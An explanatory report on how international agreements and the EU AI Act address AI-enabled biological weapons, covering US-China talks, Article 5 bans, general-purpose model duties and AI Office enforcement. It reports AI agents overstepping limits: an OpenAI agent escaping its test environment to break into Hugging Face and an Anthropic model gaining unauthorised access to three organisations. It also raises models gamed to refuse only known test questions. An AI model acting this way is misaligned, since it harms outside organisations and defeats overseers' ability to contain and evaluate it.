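Lewis would rather amend existing agreements than write a new one for AI, and thinks a new one may never be needed. Formally amending the Convention is slow and binds only the parties that accept the amendment. A joint declaration at the 2027 review conference would be quicker. The parties could state that Article I covers AI-designed agents and design work done on a computer, and that Article IV requires some control over models that could help make weapons. They would still need consensus, which they failed to reach in 2022.

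### What governments have agreed about AI

Some of what Lewis thought was missing has since appeared. Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, analysts said in The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* that both leaders worried about AI helping people to design bioweapons. At a summit in Washington that September, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

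Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the agreement did not make clear what sort of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The theft of a dangerous biological model, or an attempt to use one for a weapon, might qualify, but neither government has said so. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though some experts valued the working groups that came out of it.

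Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the dialogue and the channel have no means of enforcement or verification and do not amount to arms control. She compares them to voluntary Cold War measures that lowered the risk of accidental escalation by making the United States and the Soviet Union more transparent to each other. The Chinese statement after the summit, which she quotes, referred to preventing "the misuse and abuse of AI". This phrase is the closest that any language from these meetings comes to biological weapons, and it is broad enough to mean almost anything.

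The next round took place in Shenzhen in November, around a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Shared testing methods could be a first step towards the common threshold that Lewis found missing, if the tests included biology.

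Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That promise does not restrict weapons research. A general could order an AI-designed pathogen without breaking it, because a human would have made the decision.

Xi also called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Trump spoke of cooperating on AI too, but he warned that regulation could hamper innovation and rejected global rules (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). The two powers now talk, contrary to what Lewis expected, but another of his conditions is unmet because the United States does not accept that the risk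 calls for a binding agreement. The US proposal to use AI to verify compliance with the Convention would help enforce the existing ban but would not limit AI models.

Britain and the European Union want something broader. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Biological weapons are not one of the four subjects, but disclosure and independent checks could cover them if developers had to reveal what their models can do in biology.

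The EU is pursuing a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels renewed the effort after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen hoped to discuss AI governance with the new Congress but said it would take time. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, cited hacking by runaway AI agents, not biology, as the reason for the pact. In an open letter, CeSIA and The Future Society, two organisers of the red lines campaign, urged the EU to support Canada's proposed international Technology Stability Board. Lewis would expect little from forums this large, and the EU has no draft text that would show otherwise.

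### When rivalry looks like a weapons programme

Nathan Paxton, who directs global biological policy at NTI, warns that the contest over AI could itself make states suspect each other of seeking biological weapons. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on the day the leaders met in Washington in September, he argues that a laboratory's equipment shows almost nothing about a government's intent, because that intent comes from a wider strategy that may include security, prestige or the survival of the regime.

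Leaders fill that gap with guesses, and Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that they tend to assume the worst about a rival and that suspicion in one field spreads to others. American politicians and AI executives say that the United States must keep its lead and shut China out, while prominent figures put the chance that AI will end humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Someone in Beijing who hears both messages could conclude that the United States wants sole control of a catastrophic technology, and might then take American biodefence work for a weapons programme. If China responded with more secret defensive research of its own, American officials would grow suspicious in turn.

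Paxton offers a theory of how this could happen but no evidence that Chinese officials think this way. Something similar has happened before, though. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed the United States when it renounced biological weapons in 1969, and they kept building their own. The language that worries Paxton has not softened. Reuters reported that Bessent, on returning from Shenzhen, called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

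A ban on AI-developed weapons that no one can verify could make this worse, since each side could accuse the other of breaking it and neither could prove it had complied. The incident channel might do more good if officials agree in advance that a biological alarm is a reason to use it.

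## The EU AI Act's banned practices and why biological weapons are not among them

The EU AI Act does not list biological weapons among its banned practices, and no item on the list would cover them without a strained reading. The banned practices are ways of selling and using AI that violate fundamental rights, such as social scoring. Other laws already made it a crime to develop a biological weapon. The Act also excludes military systems and scientific research, so it would not apply to a state weapons programme even if the list included biological weapons.

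### Four levels of risk

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the top level, "unacceptable risk". The second level is high-risk systems, such as software that scores exams or sorts job applications. Companies may sell these if they meet requirements on risk management, data and documentation. Systems at the third level carry only transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot. Everything else counts as minimal risk.

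General-purpose models have their own rules outside these four levels, and it is mainly through those rules that the Act deals with biological risk.

### The list in Article 5

The table below summarises Article 5 as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act. The table lists ten practices, but the Commission counts nine because it treats points (ba) and (bb) as one.

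| Point | Banned practice | Bearing on biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulating or deceiving people into harmful decisions | Only if the AI tricks someone into helping |
| (b) | Exploiting a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to the same end | Only if the AI preys on a vulnerable helper |
| (ba) | Making realistic intimate or sexual imagery of a real person without consent | None |
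| (bb) | Making child sexual abuse material | None |
| (c) | Social scoring that leads to unfair treatment | None |
| (d) | Predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality | Restricts one way of looking for suspects |
| (e) | Building face databases by untargeted scraping | None |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | None |
| (g) | Using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation | None |
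| (h) | Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions | The exceptions include terrorist threats |

Eight of these bans have applied since February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added points (ba) and (bb), which have applied since 2 December 2026.

The two new bans work differently for suppliers and users. A supplier may not provide a system intended to make the forbidden material. It also may not provide a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such material, without significant technical modification, if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A user breaks the bans only by using a system in order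 to make the material, so generating an image by accident is not a violation.

### Could an existing item cover biological weapons?

None of the ten items mentions weapons. The word appears only in Annex II, a list of serious crimes attached to point (h) that includes terrorism and illicit trafficking in weapons. Article 5's closest link to biological weapons is that it allows police to use live facial recognition to find a suspect in one of those crimes.

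Of the banned practices, harmful manipulation, in point (a), could most plausibly be read to cover biological weapons. The ban requires that an AI system use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and that the person then make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that answers a would-be attacker's questions does none of this to the attacker, who already wanted the weapon. The eventual victims are harmed, but not through any decision the chatbot influenced them to make.

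Point (a) could apply if an AI agent deceived a supplier's staff into approving a dangerous order, because the staff would have made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it could harm other people. But the offence would be the deception. An AI that gave the same attacker better scientific help without deceiving anyone would not breach Article 5. Point (b) is narrower still, since it requires the system to exploit a vulnerable person.

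The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the Commission's guidelines on the Article 5 bans, explains that the bans apply to general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots, and that "use" includes misuse. However, misuse is banned only if it amounts to one of the listed practices.

Point (d) could even make an attacker harder to catch. It bans software that predicts solely from someone's profile or personality whether they will commit a crime, so police could not buy a program that picked out likely bioterrorists that way. They could still use AI to help assess a suspect from objective facts, such as an attempt to buy a dangerous pathogen.

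### The high-risk list

Annex III lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. None of them covers biological research or weapons. Critical infrastructure comes closest because it deals with physical safety, but it covers safety components used in managing things like road traffic and the water supply, and a biological design tool is not one of these.

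A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates and that needs an outside assessment before sale, such as a medical device or diagnostic test. An AI system that diagnoses an infection from a blood sample may therefore face strict requirements, but this rule imposes none on a tool that proposes new viral genomes.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III by itself, but only within the eight existing areas. Adding a ninth area for biology would require new legislation.

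### The military and research exclusions

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems that are on the market or in use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion applies whether a ministry, a private contractor or a university does the work.

Recital 24, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives two reasons for excluding military, defence and national security uses of AI. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, which have their own rules for it. Military and defence activities are subject to public international law, which the recital calls the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in that context. For biological weapons, that framework is the Biological Weapons Convention.

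The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a company selling the same system to civilian and military customers still has to comply with the Act. If a defence ministry bought an ordinary chatbot, the chatbot's maker would have to follow the Act, but the Act would not cover the ministry's military use of it.

Two further exclusions protect research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service, but does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

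If a European government secretly built a design tool for a weapons programme and ran it in a military laboratory, Article 2(3) would put the tool outside the Act. If the government disguised the laboratory as a civilian institute, the institute could claim the research exclusion instead. A regulator might eventually discover the disguise, but proof that the real purpose was military would make the Article 2(3) exclusion apply. A programme outside Europe would usually have no connection to the EU market.

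Such a programme would still breach the Convention, but the officials who enforce the AI Act would have no power over it.

### Why the list looks as it does

The AI Act is mainly a law about products. Article 1 states that its purpose is to improve the internal market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the targets of Article 5 as manipulation, exploitation, social control and surveillance. Companies might openly sell AI for these purposes, and public authorities might openly buy it. Before the Act, a city council that wanted to score its residents' behaviour could have argued that no law clearly prohibited it, whereas developing a biological weapon was already clearly illegal.

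An AI practice that is not on Article 5's list can still be illegal, because the article's last paragraph preserves any prohibition that applies when a practice breaks other EU law. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal study, describes the article's own restrictive scope as limited and also examines prohibitions on AI from outside it.

Since the 2026 amendments, the fact that biological weapons are already illegal is no longer enough by itself to justify leaving them off Article 5's list of banned practices. The amendments added child sexual abuse material to the list even though it was already a crime, and their preamble acknowledges the overlap with criminal law. Lawmakers added it because AI tools for making such material were already in wide use, and because they wanted to spell out what suppliers must do to prevent it.

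### Where EU law punishes the conduct

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2017/541* (2017), known as the Terrorism Directive, requires member states to treat a list of serious acts as terrorist offences. The list, in Article 3, covers making, possessing, acquiring, transporting, supplying or using biological weapons, as well as "research into, and development of" them. The directive does not mention AI, but it applies whatever tools the person used.

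The act must be intentional and capable of seriously damaging a country or an international organisation. The person must also have one of three aims: to seriously intimidate a population, to unduly compel a government or international organisation to do or not do something, or to seriously destabilise or destroy the basic structures of a country or international organisation.

The directive covers research, which is an earlier stage than the Convention's wording clearly covers. Someone who had only designed an agent on a computer for a terrorist attack would find it hard to deny having researched a weapon. Prosecutors would still have to prove the terrorist aim, and a sequence file alone would rarely be enough.

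The directive also makes it a crime to receive training for terrorism. Under its preamble, self-study over the internet counts as training if the person actively seeks out the material and intends to commit or contribute to a terrorist offence. Asking a chatbot for instructions with that intention would probably qualify, but collecting the same material for academic purposes would not. A court may infer the person's intention from the type of material and how often they consulted it, so chat logs could be important evidence.

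National law sets most of the sentences, but these must normally be heavier than those for the same act without a terrorist aim. The maximum sentence for leading a terrorist group must be at least 15 years in prison.

The directive does not cover everyone who might develop a biological weapon:

- A person who wants to poison a relative or sell a toxin for profit may have no terrorist aim. National laws on murder or biological weapons would have to deal with the case.
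- The directive does not govern armed forces during armed conflict, or a state's military forces in their official duties where other international law applies. Like recital 24 of the AI Act, this leaves a state programme to the Convention.
- An AI company is not guilty of providing training for terrorism just because its model answered a terrorist's questions. The offence requires someone to give instruction for a terrorist purpose, knowing that the recipient means to use it that way.

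Denmark and Ireland did not take part in the directive when the EU adopted it, but Ireland has since moved to apply it. The Oireachtas' *Criminal Justice (Terrorist Offences) (Amendment) Bill 2025* (2025) aimed to give it "full effect", and the Law Reform Commission's revised version of Ireland's terrorism law, the *Criminal Justice (Terrorist Offences) Act 2005* (2005), now includes the directive's text as a schedule. Ireland also has a Biological Weapons Act from 2011. Denmark must rely on its own criminal law, which Article IV of the Convention requires it to have.

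### Fines for breaching Article 5

A company that breaks one of the bans in Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A firm with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €1.4 billion, while a small biotech company with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €700,000. An EU institution can be fined up to €1.5 million. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined.

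National authorities enforce most of the bans. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, generally has sole responsibility when the same company or corporate group makes both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, according to the law firm Cooley. That would include the best-known chatbots. Early in 2026, a year after the first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5.

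### How lawmakers could add an item

The Commission must assess once a year whether Article 5's list of banned practices needs changing, and send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote. It cannot change the list itself, and adding a practice requires ordinary legislation, which the Commission proposes and both the Parliament and the Council must approve.

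The 2026 additions show that new bans can be added quickly. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the Act, and it proposed no changes to Article 5. Political groups in the Parliament and several governments then pushed for the new bans. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, the Council settled its position on 13 March 2026, the Parliament followed on 26 March, and the two reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. The Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The bans took effect on 2 December, just over a year after the Commission's proposal.

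A ban on AI for biological weapons might take longer than the 2026 bans did. Lawmakers added those bans to a bill that was already in progress, under pressure to postpone other parts of the Act before an August deadline. The 2026 bans also dealt with apps that were already hurting large numbers of people. No company advertises an app for making biological weapons, and there is no known attack with an AI-developed biological weapon.

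### What a biological weapons item would change

A new item would mainly affect suppliers. The Terrorism Directive punishes the person who seeks the weapon, but it does little about a company that carelessly sells that person a capable tool. If lawmakers copied the test from the 2026 bans, a company would break the law by supplying an AI system that foreseeably helps people make biological weapons and lacks reasonable safeguards.

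This would affect makers of commercial biological design tools most, because many of their products are too specialised to count as general-purpose models. Makers of large chatbots already have duties on biological risk, so the main change for them would be a higher maximum fine, 7% of turnover instead of the 3% that applies to breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. Open-source systems would also be covered, since the Act's exemption for them does not extend to practices banned in Article 5.

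A ban on biological weapons uses would be much harder to write than the 2026 bans were. A reviewer can usually recognise a forbidden image by looking at it, but a protein sequence does not show whether its designer wants a medicine or a weapon. This problem arose when Anthropic's classifier let the orthopoxvirus grant application through. Regulators would have to decide whether such a safeguard is "adequate", and experts could reasonably disagree.

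Lawmakers could avoid the problem by banning only systems intended for weapons, but then the ban would apply to almost nobody. They could instead ban systems above a certain capability level. That would also affect vaccine research, and it would require the kind of agreed threshold that James Lewis says nobody yet knows how to write.

Other gaps would remain. Article 5 applies to AI systems, meaning working products, so a developer who published only a model's weights could argue that the weights were not yet a system. The Act also exempts individuals from users' duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. A court might well refuse to treat preparing an attack as a personal activity, but by then the attacker would face far more serious charges. Article 2(3) would still exclude state programmes from the Act.

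A new area in Annex III would suit biological design tools better than a ban. Companies could keep selling them, but would first have to assess foreseeable misuse and reduce the risks. The Commission must report by 2 August 2028 on whether the annex needs new areas. Even if one were added for these tools, a tool that a university built and offered solely for scientific research would remain exempt under Article 2(6).

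## How the AI Act reaches biological risk through general-purpose models

The AI Act deals with biological weapons mainly through duties on the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. These companies must assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and reduce that risk. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine them if they don't. Most biological design tools probably fall outside these duties, because the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose only if it generates language, images or video.

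### When a model counts as general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. A developer can't easily tell from this wording whether a model qualifies, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler test. A model normally qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, or FLOP) and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) typically takes about that much computing.

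The test has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much computing went into it. In exceptional cases, a model that fails the test can still qualify if it is general enough and can do enough different things. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

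The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties concerns weapons. The duties relevant to biological risk apply only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

### The 10^25 threshold and designation

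A general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk class in two ways, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. One is to have "high impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate, before the main training run begins, how much the training will use. The AI Office can therefore learn about a model before it has been trained.

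A provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the computing power used to train it, but it may not argue that its safeguards have removed the risk. A company with an excellent filter for biology questions still has all the duties, and the filter counts only as a way of meeting them.

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as part of the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, training data, kinds of input and output, and number of users.

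Training compute is a crude measure of biological danger. A model could pass 10^25 FLOP with most of the biology removed from its training data, and a smaller model trained heavily on virology could fall well below that threshold. The threshold is useful because a company can calculate a model's training compute before anyone has tested the model. Designation exists partly to cover models that are dangerous but fall below it.

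### Recital 110 and Article 55

The Act's clearest reference to biological weapons is in its explanatory preamble. *Recital 110*, on the European Commission's website, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those that need attention, including "the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered", such as for developing or using weapons. Under the recital, a model's risk depends partly on its access to tools, how its developer releases it and whether users could remove its guardrails.

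A recital helps courts to interpret a law but creates no duties of its own. Those are in Article 55, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page. The provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use;
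- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

The duty on cybersecurity matters for biology because someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the company's filters.

Article 55 does not specify how much risk is too much. A company could test its model, find that it gives some help with weapons, add a filter, and still not know whether the law allowed it to release the model.

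### How the Code of Practice turns the duties into tasks

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a more detailed procedure. Signing is voluntary. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). A company can rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55, and one that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

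Under that chapter, a company first identifies the risks its model might pose. It must include biology, because chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is one of four categories that every signatory has to assess. The others are loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For biology, the company would describe how harm might occur, for instance if a beginner used the model to find out why an experiment failed.

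The company then evaluates the model, using methods such as written exams, attempts to get past the safeguards, or laboratory trials with people, like the one with 153 beginners. The Code also generally expects independent evaluators to test the model, with exceptions such as when the company can't find a qualified one.

The company must also define risk tiers, which are levels of capability that call for stronger precautions. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds are examples. If the company judges the remaining risk unacceptable, the Code requires it to hold the model back or withdraw it until better safeguards reduce the risk. These might include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, or restricting some abilities to vetted users.

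Finally, the company has to send the AI Office a report on the model's risks around the time of release, and report serious incidents by set deadlines. An initial report is due within five days of learning of a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, and within ten days for an incident in which someone has died.

The Act's reporting rules have a gap that matters especially for biological weapons. The Act defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred, such as a death, serious damage to health or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a biological incident would not clearly meet the definition until people were already ill. Anthropic's five cases of scientists using Claude for worrying biology involved no known injury, so they were probably not serious incidents, and a company that found similar cases could choose not to report them.

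### GovAI's criticisms

The Code lets companies choose their own tests and tiers. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI on 19 October 2026, identifies three problems that make it hard for the AI Office to supervise the companies.

The Office can't easily compare companies, because their methods, baselines and report formats differ. For example, the Boston trial measured uplift in completed laboratory tasks, while Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 measured it in working days saved, and nobody could convert one result into the other.

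Companies also concentrate on the ordinary public version of a model and pay less consistent attention to other arrangements that may change its biological risk, such as trusted access programmes, which give vetted customers abilities the public does not get. The Office can see little of how companies monitor new evidence of biological risk, report it to senior staff and respond to it.

GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five areas. Companies should:

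1. evaluate the biological risks of trusted access separately;
2. set up processes for monitoring, escalating and reporting biological incidents after release;
3. report how well their safeguards work and hold up against people trying to misuse biology;
4. state in advance which response follows when a model crosses a capability threshold;
5. report biological uplift in a standard format.

Item 2 could close the gap in the reporting rules if the new processes covered attempts as well as harm. Item 4 would make it harder for a company to reach a threshold and then decide that it required little action. The trusted access proposal would apply to arrangements like Anthropic's for Mythos. Vetting keeps out casual users, but a state programme working through a respectable institute might pass it.

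Some of the recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. GovAI belongs to the consortium that won the Office's contract for work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so it has some stake in more testing, though the problems it describes are easy to see in the companies' own reports.

### The gap for biological design tools

These rules apply only to general-purpose models. Melissa Hopkins, a policy adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (2025) that the Commission's guidelines leave out the models that could do the most damage. She fears that biological models might one day help someone make a disease deadlier or more contagious. The Code covers both that danger and the risk that chatbots let more people attempt an attack, but a developer who read the guidelines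 could reasonably conclude that the Act does not cover biological models.

Her main example is ESM3, a family of protein models from the American company EvolutionaryScale. A user gives ESM3 part of the information about a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it predicts the rest. It has many uses in medicine, but it can't hold a conversation or write an essay.

Hopkins thinks the AI Office could cover such models without changing the Act, for example by treating protein or DNA sequences as a language. The guidelines require a model to "generate language" without specifying human language. A footnote counts computer code as text, so the Commission was not thinking only of ordinary speech and writing. But the same footnote weakens her case, since the Commission could have mentioned biological sequences there and did not. The guidelines also say that language matters because models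 can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. ESM3 arguably stores knowledge about proteins, but nobody can use it to discuss anything else.

Her other route is the exception for models that fail the test but are still general enough. ESM3 can perform several tasks within protein science, so it may qualify if generality within one field is enough.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the best argument from the Act itself for covering a model like ESM3.

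Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data using self-supervision, should count as general. Even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs the Commission should consider when designating a model, which suggests that lawmakers had biology in mind. The Commission could therefore declare ESM3 general-purpose and then designate it under Article 51.

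Qureshi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. The Commission can designate a model under Annex XIII only if the model is already general-purpose. The annex's mention of biological sequences could refer to a chatbot that reads DNA as well as text. The guidelines also give a model trained specifically for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems" as an example of an out-of-scope model, and a protein model seems very similar. The Act is ambiguous, but the Commission's current reading most likely excludes ESM3.

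The amount of computing used to train ESM3 makes the gap wider than either paper suggests. Hopkins gives about 10^24 FLOP for the largest version, while Qureshi and colleagues attribute that figure to the smallest. Hopkins must be right, because at a common estimate of six operations per parameter for each unit of training data, the smallest version would have had to go through its 771 billion units about 165 times to reach that total. A single pass takes around 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, far below the Commission's figure of 10^23. Anyone can download the smallest version, while users reach the larger ones through the company's filtered online service. If the Commission dropped the language requirement and kept the computing figure, it would clearly cover only the largest version, which already has filters, and would probably miss the smallest.

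Classifying a model as general-purpose would not achieve much by itself either. Training the largest ESM3 model took about a tenth of the computing that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. Without a designation, its provider would have to produce documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary, and the Act waives most of the documentation for open-source models. Hopkins wants general guidance because case-by-case decisions would miss models that nobody refers to the Office. But under the present thresholds, the duties on biological risk would still depend on designating models one at a time.

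Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission revise its guidelines, which it can do alone, and designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk. Lawmakers could also amend Article 51 so that a model can carry systemic risk without being general-purpose. This would be the cleanest solution but also the slowest. The EU could add biological models to its export control list for dual-use goods, but that would not restrict anyone inside the Union.

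How urgent this is depends on what the tools can do. Qureshi and colleagues judged from ESM3's documentation, without testing the model, that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. The evidence on design tools still shows large limits, especially in predicting how a virus would behave in people. The Act also reaches the tools indirectly. If a company's general-purpose model can operate a design tool for its user, recital 110's reference to tool access means the company should assess the two in combination.

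### What the AI Office can do

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

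The Office usually starts with a request for information. A company that ignores one, or gives a false or misleading answer, can face a fine for that alone. If the answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can then require the company to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand a model's source code and weights for an evaluation, along with the same access that the company's employees have. The Commission may also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This power is useful for biology because a company that saw the test questions could train its model to refuse those and little else.

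The regulation also lets the Commission take urgent measures before formal proceedings begin. For example, it can keep a model off the market if the evidence appears to show a breach and there is a risk of serious damage to health. That would work against a chatbot on a company's own servers, but it would do far less about a model whose weights other people had already downloaded.

The Office had more than 140 staff before its powers began, and over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Office has hired outside help on biology. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, announced in February that the Office had chosen it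 to develop evaluations of biological threats, as part of a consortium led by the AI safety group FAR.AI.

### The first requests to companies

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers.

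In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. One OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Office found them insufficient. By late November, Uuk noted, the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices.

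None of the publicly described requests concerns biological weapons. The additional questions on Article 55 may concern them, since the article covers every systemic risk and Virkkunen has said that the requests cover external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Anthropic found its five biology cases through monitoring. But the visible enforcement has followed the incidents that made headlines, which were about hacking.

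The hacking investigation could still decide whether the Act covers biological risks from models that are not yet on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover testing. If they are right, the Office could do little about a company that let an unreleased model design dangerous organisms in-house. The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 refers to risks from a model's "development" and that, under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, so the duties should also cover that stage once the model is on sale. This argument is weaker for a model that the company never sells.

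### Relying on what companies declare

According to Uuk, the signatories of the open letter urging the EU to support a Technology Stability Board also complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, for example about computing and test results, and to move on from information requests to evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary.

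The criticism is fair, because a company estimates its own computing, tests its own model, defines its own tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Office can fine a company for misleading answers only if it discovers that they are misleading. The Office has opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A whistleblower could reveal a suppressed test result that no outside expert would find.

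The law now lets the Office test models itself, and it could use the biological evaluations it has commissioned. Four months after its powers began, though, it had not announced a formal evaluation of any model. Until it carries one out, oversight of biological risk works much like the companies' voluntary reporting, except that companies could be fined.

### One example with four actors

Suppose a university trains a model that writes new genomes and releases the model for free, and a large AI company sells a chatbot that can explain biology and operate scientific software. A terrorist cell in Europe then asks the chatbot for help with a biological weapon, while a state's military laboratory secretly uses the genome model to design one.

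| Actor | What the AI Act requires | Other rules | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military laboratory | Nothing | The Convention | Other states, the Security Council |
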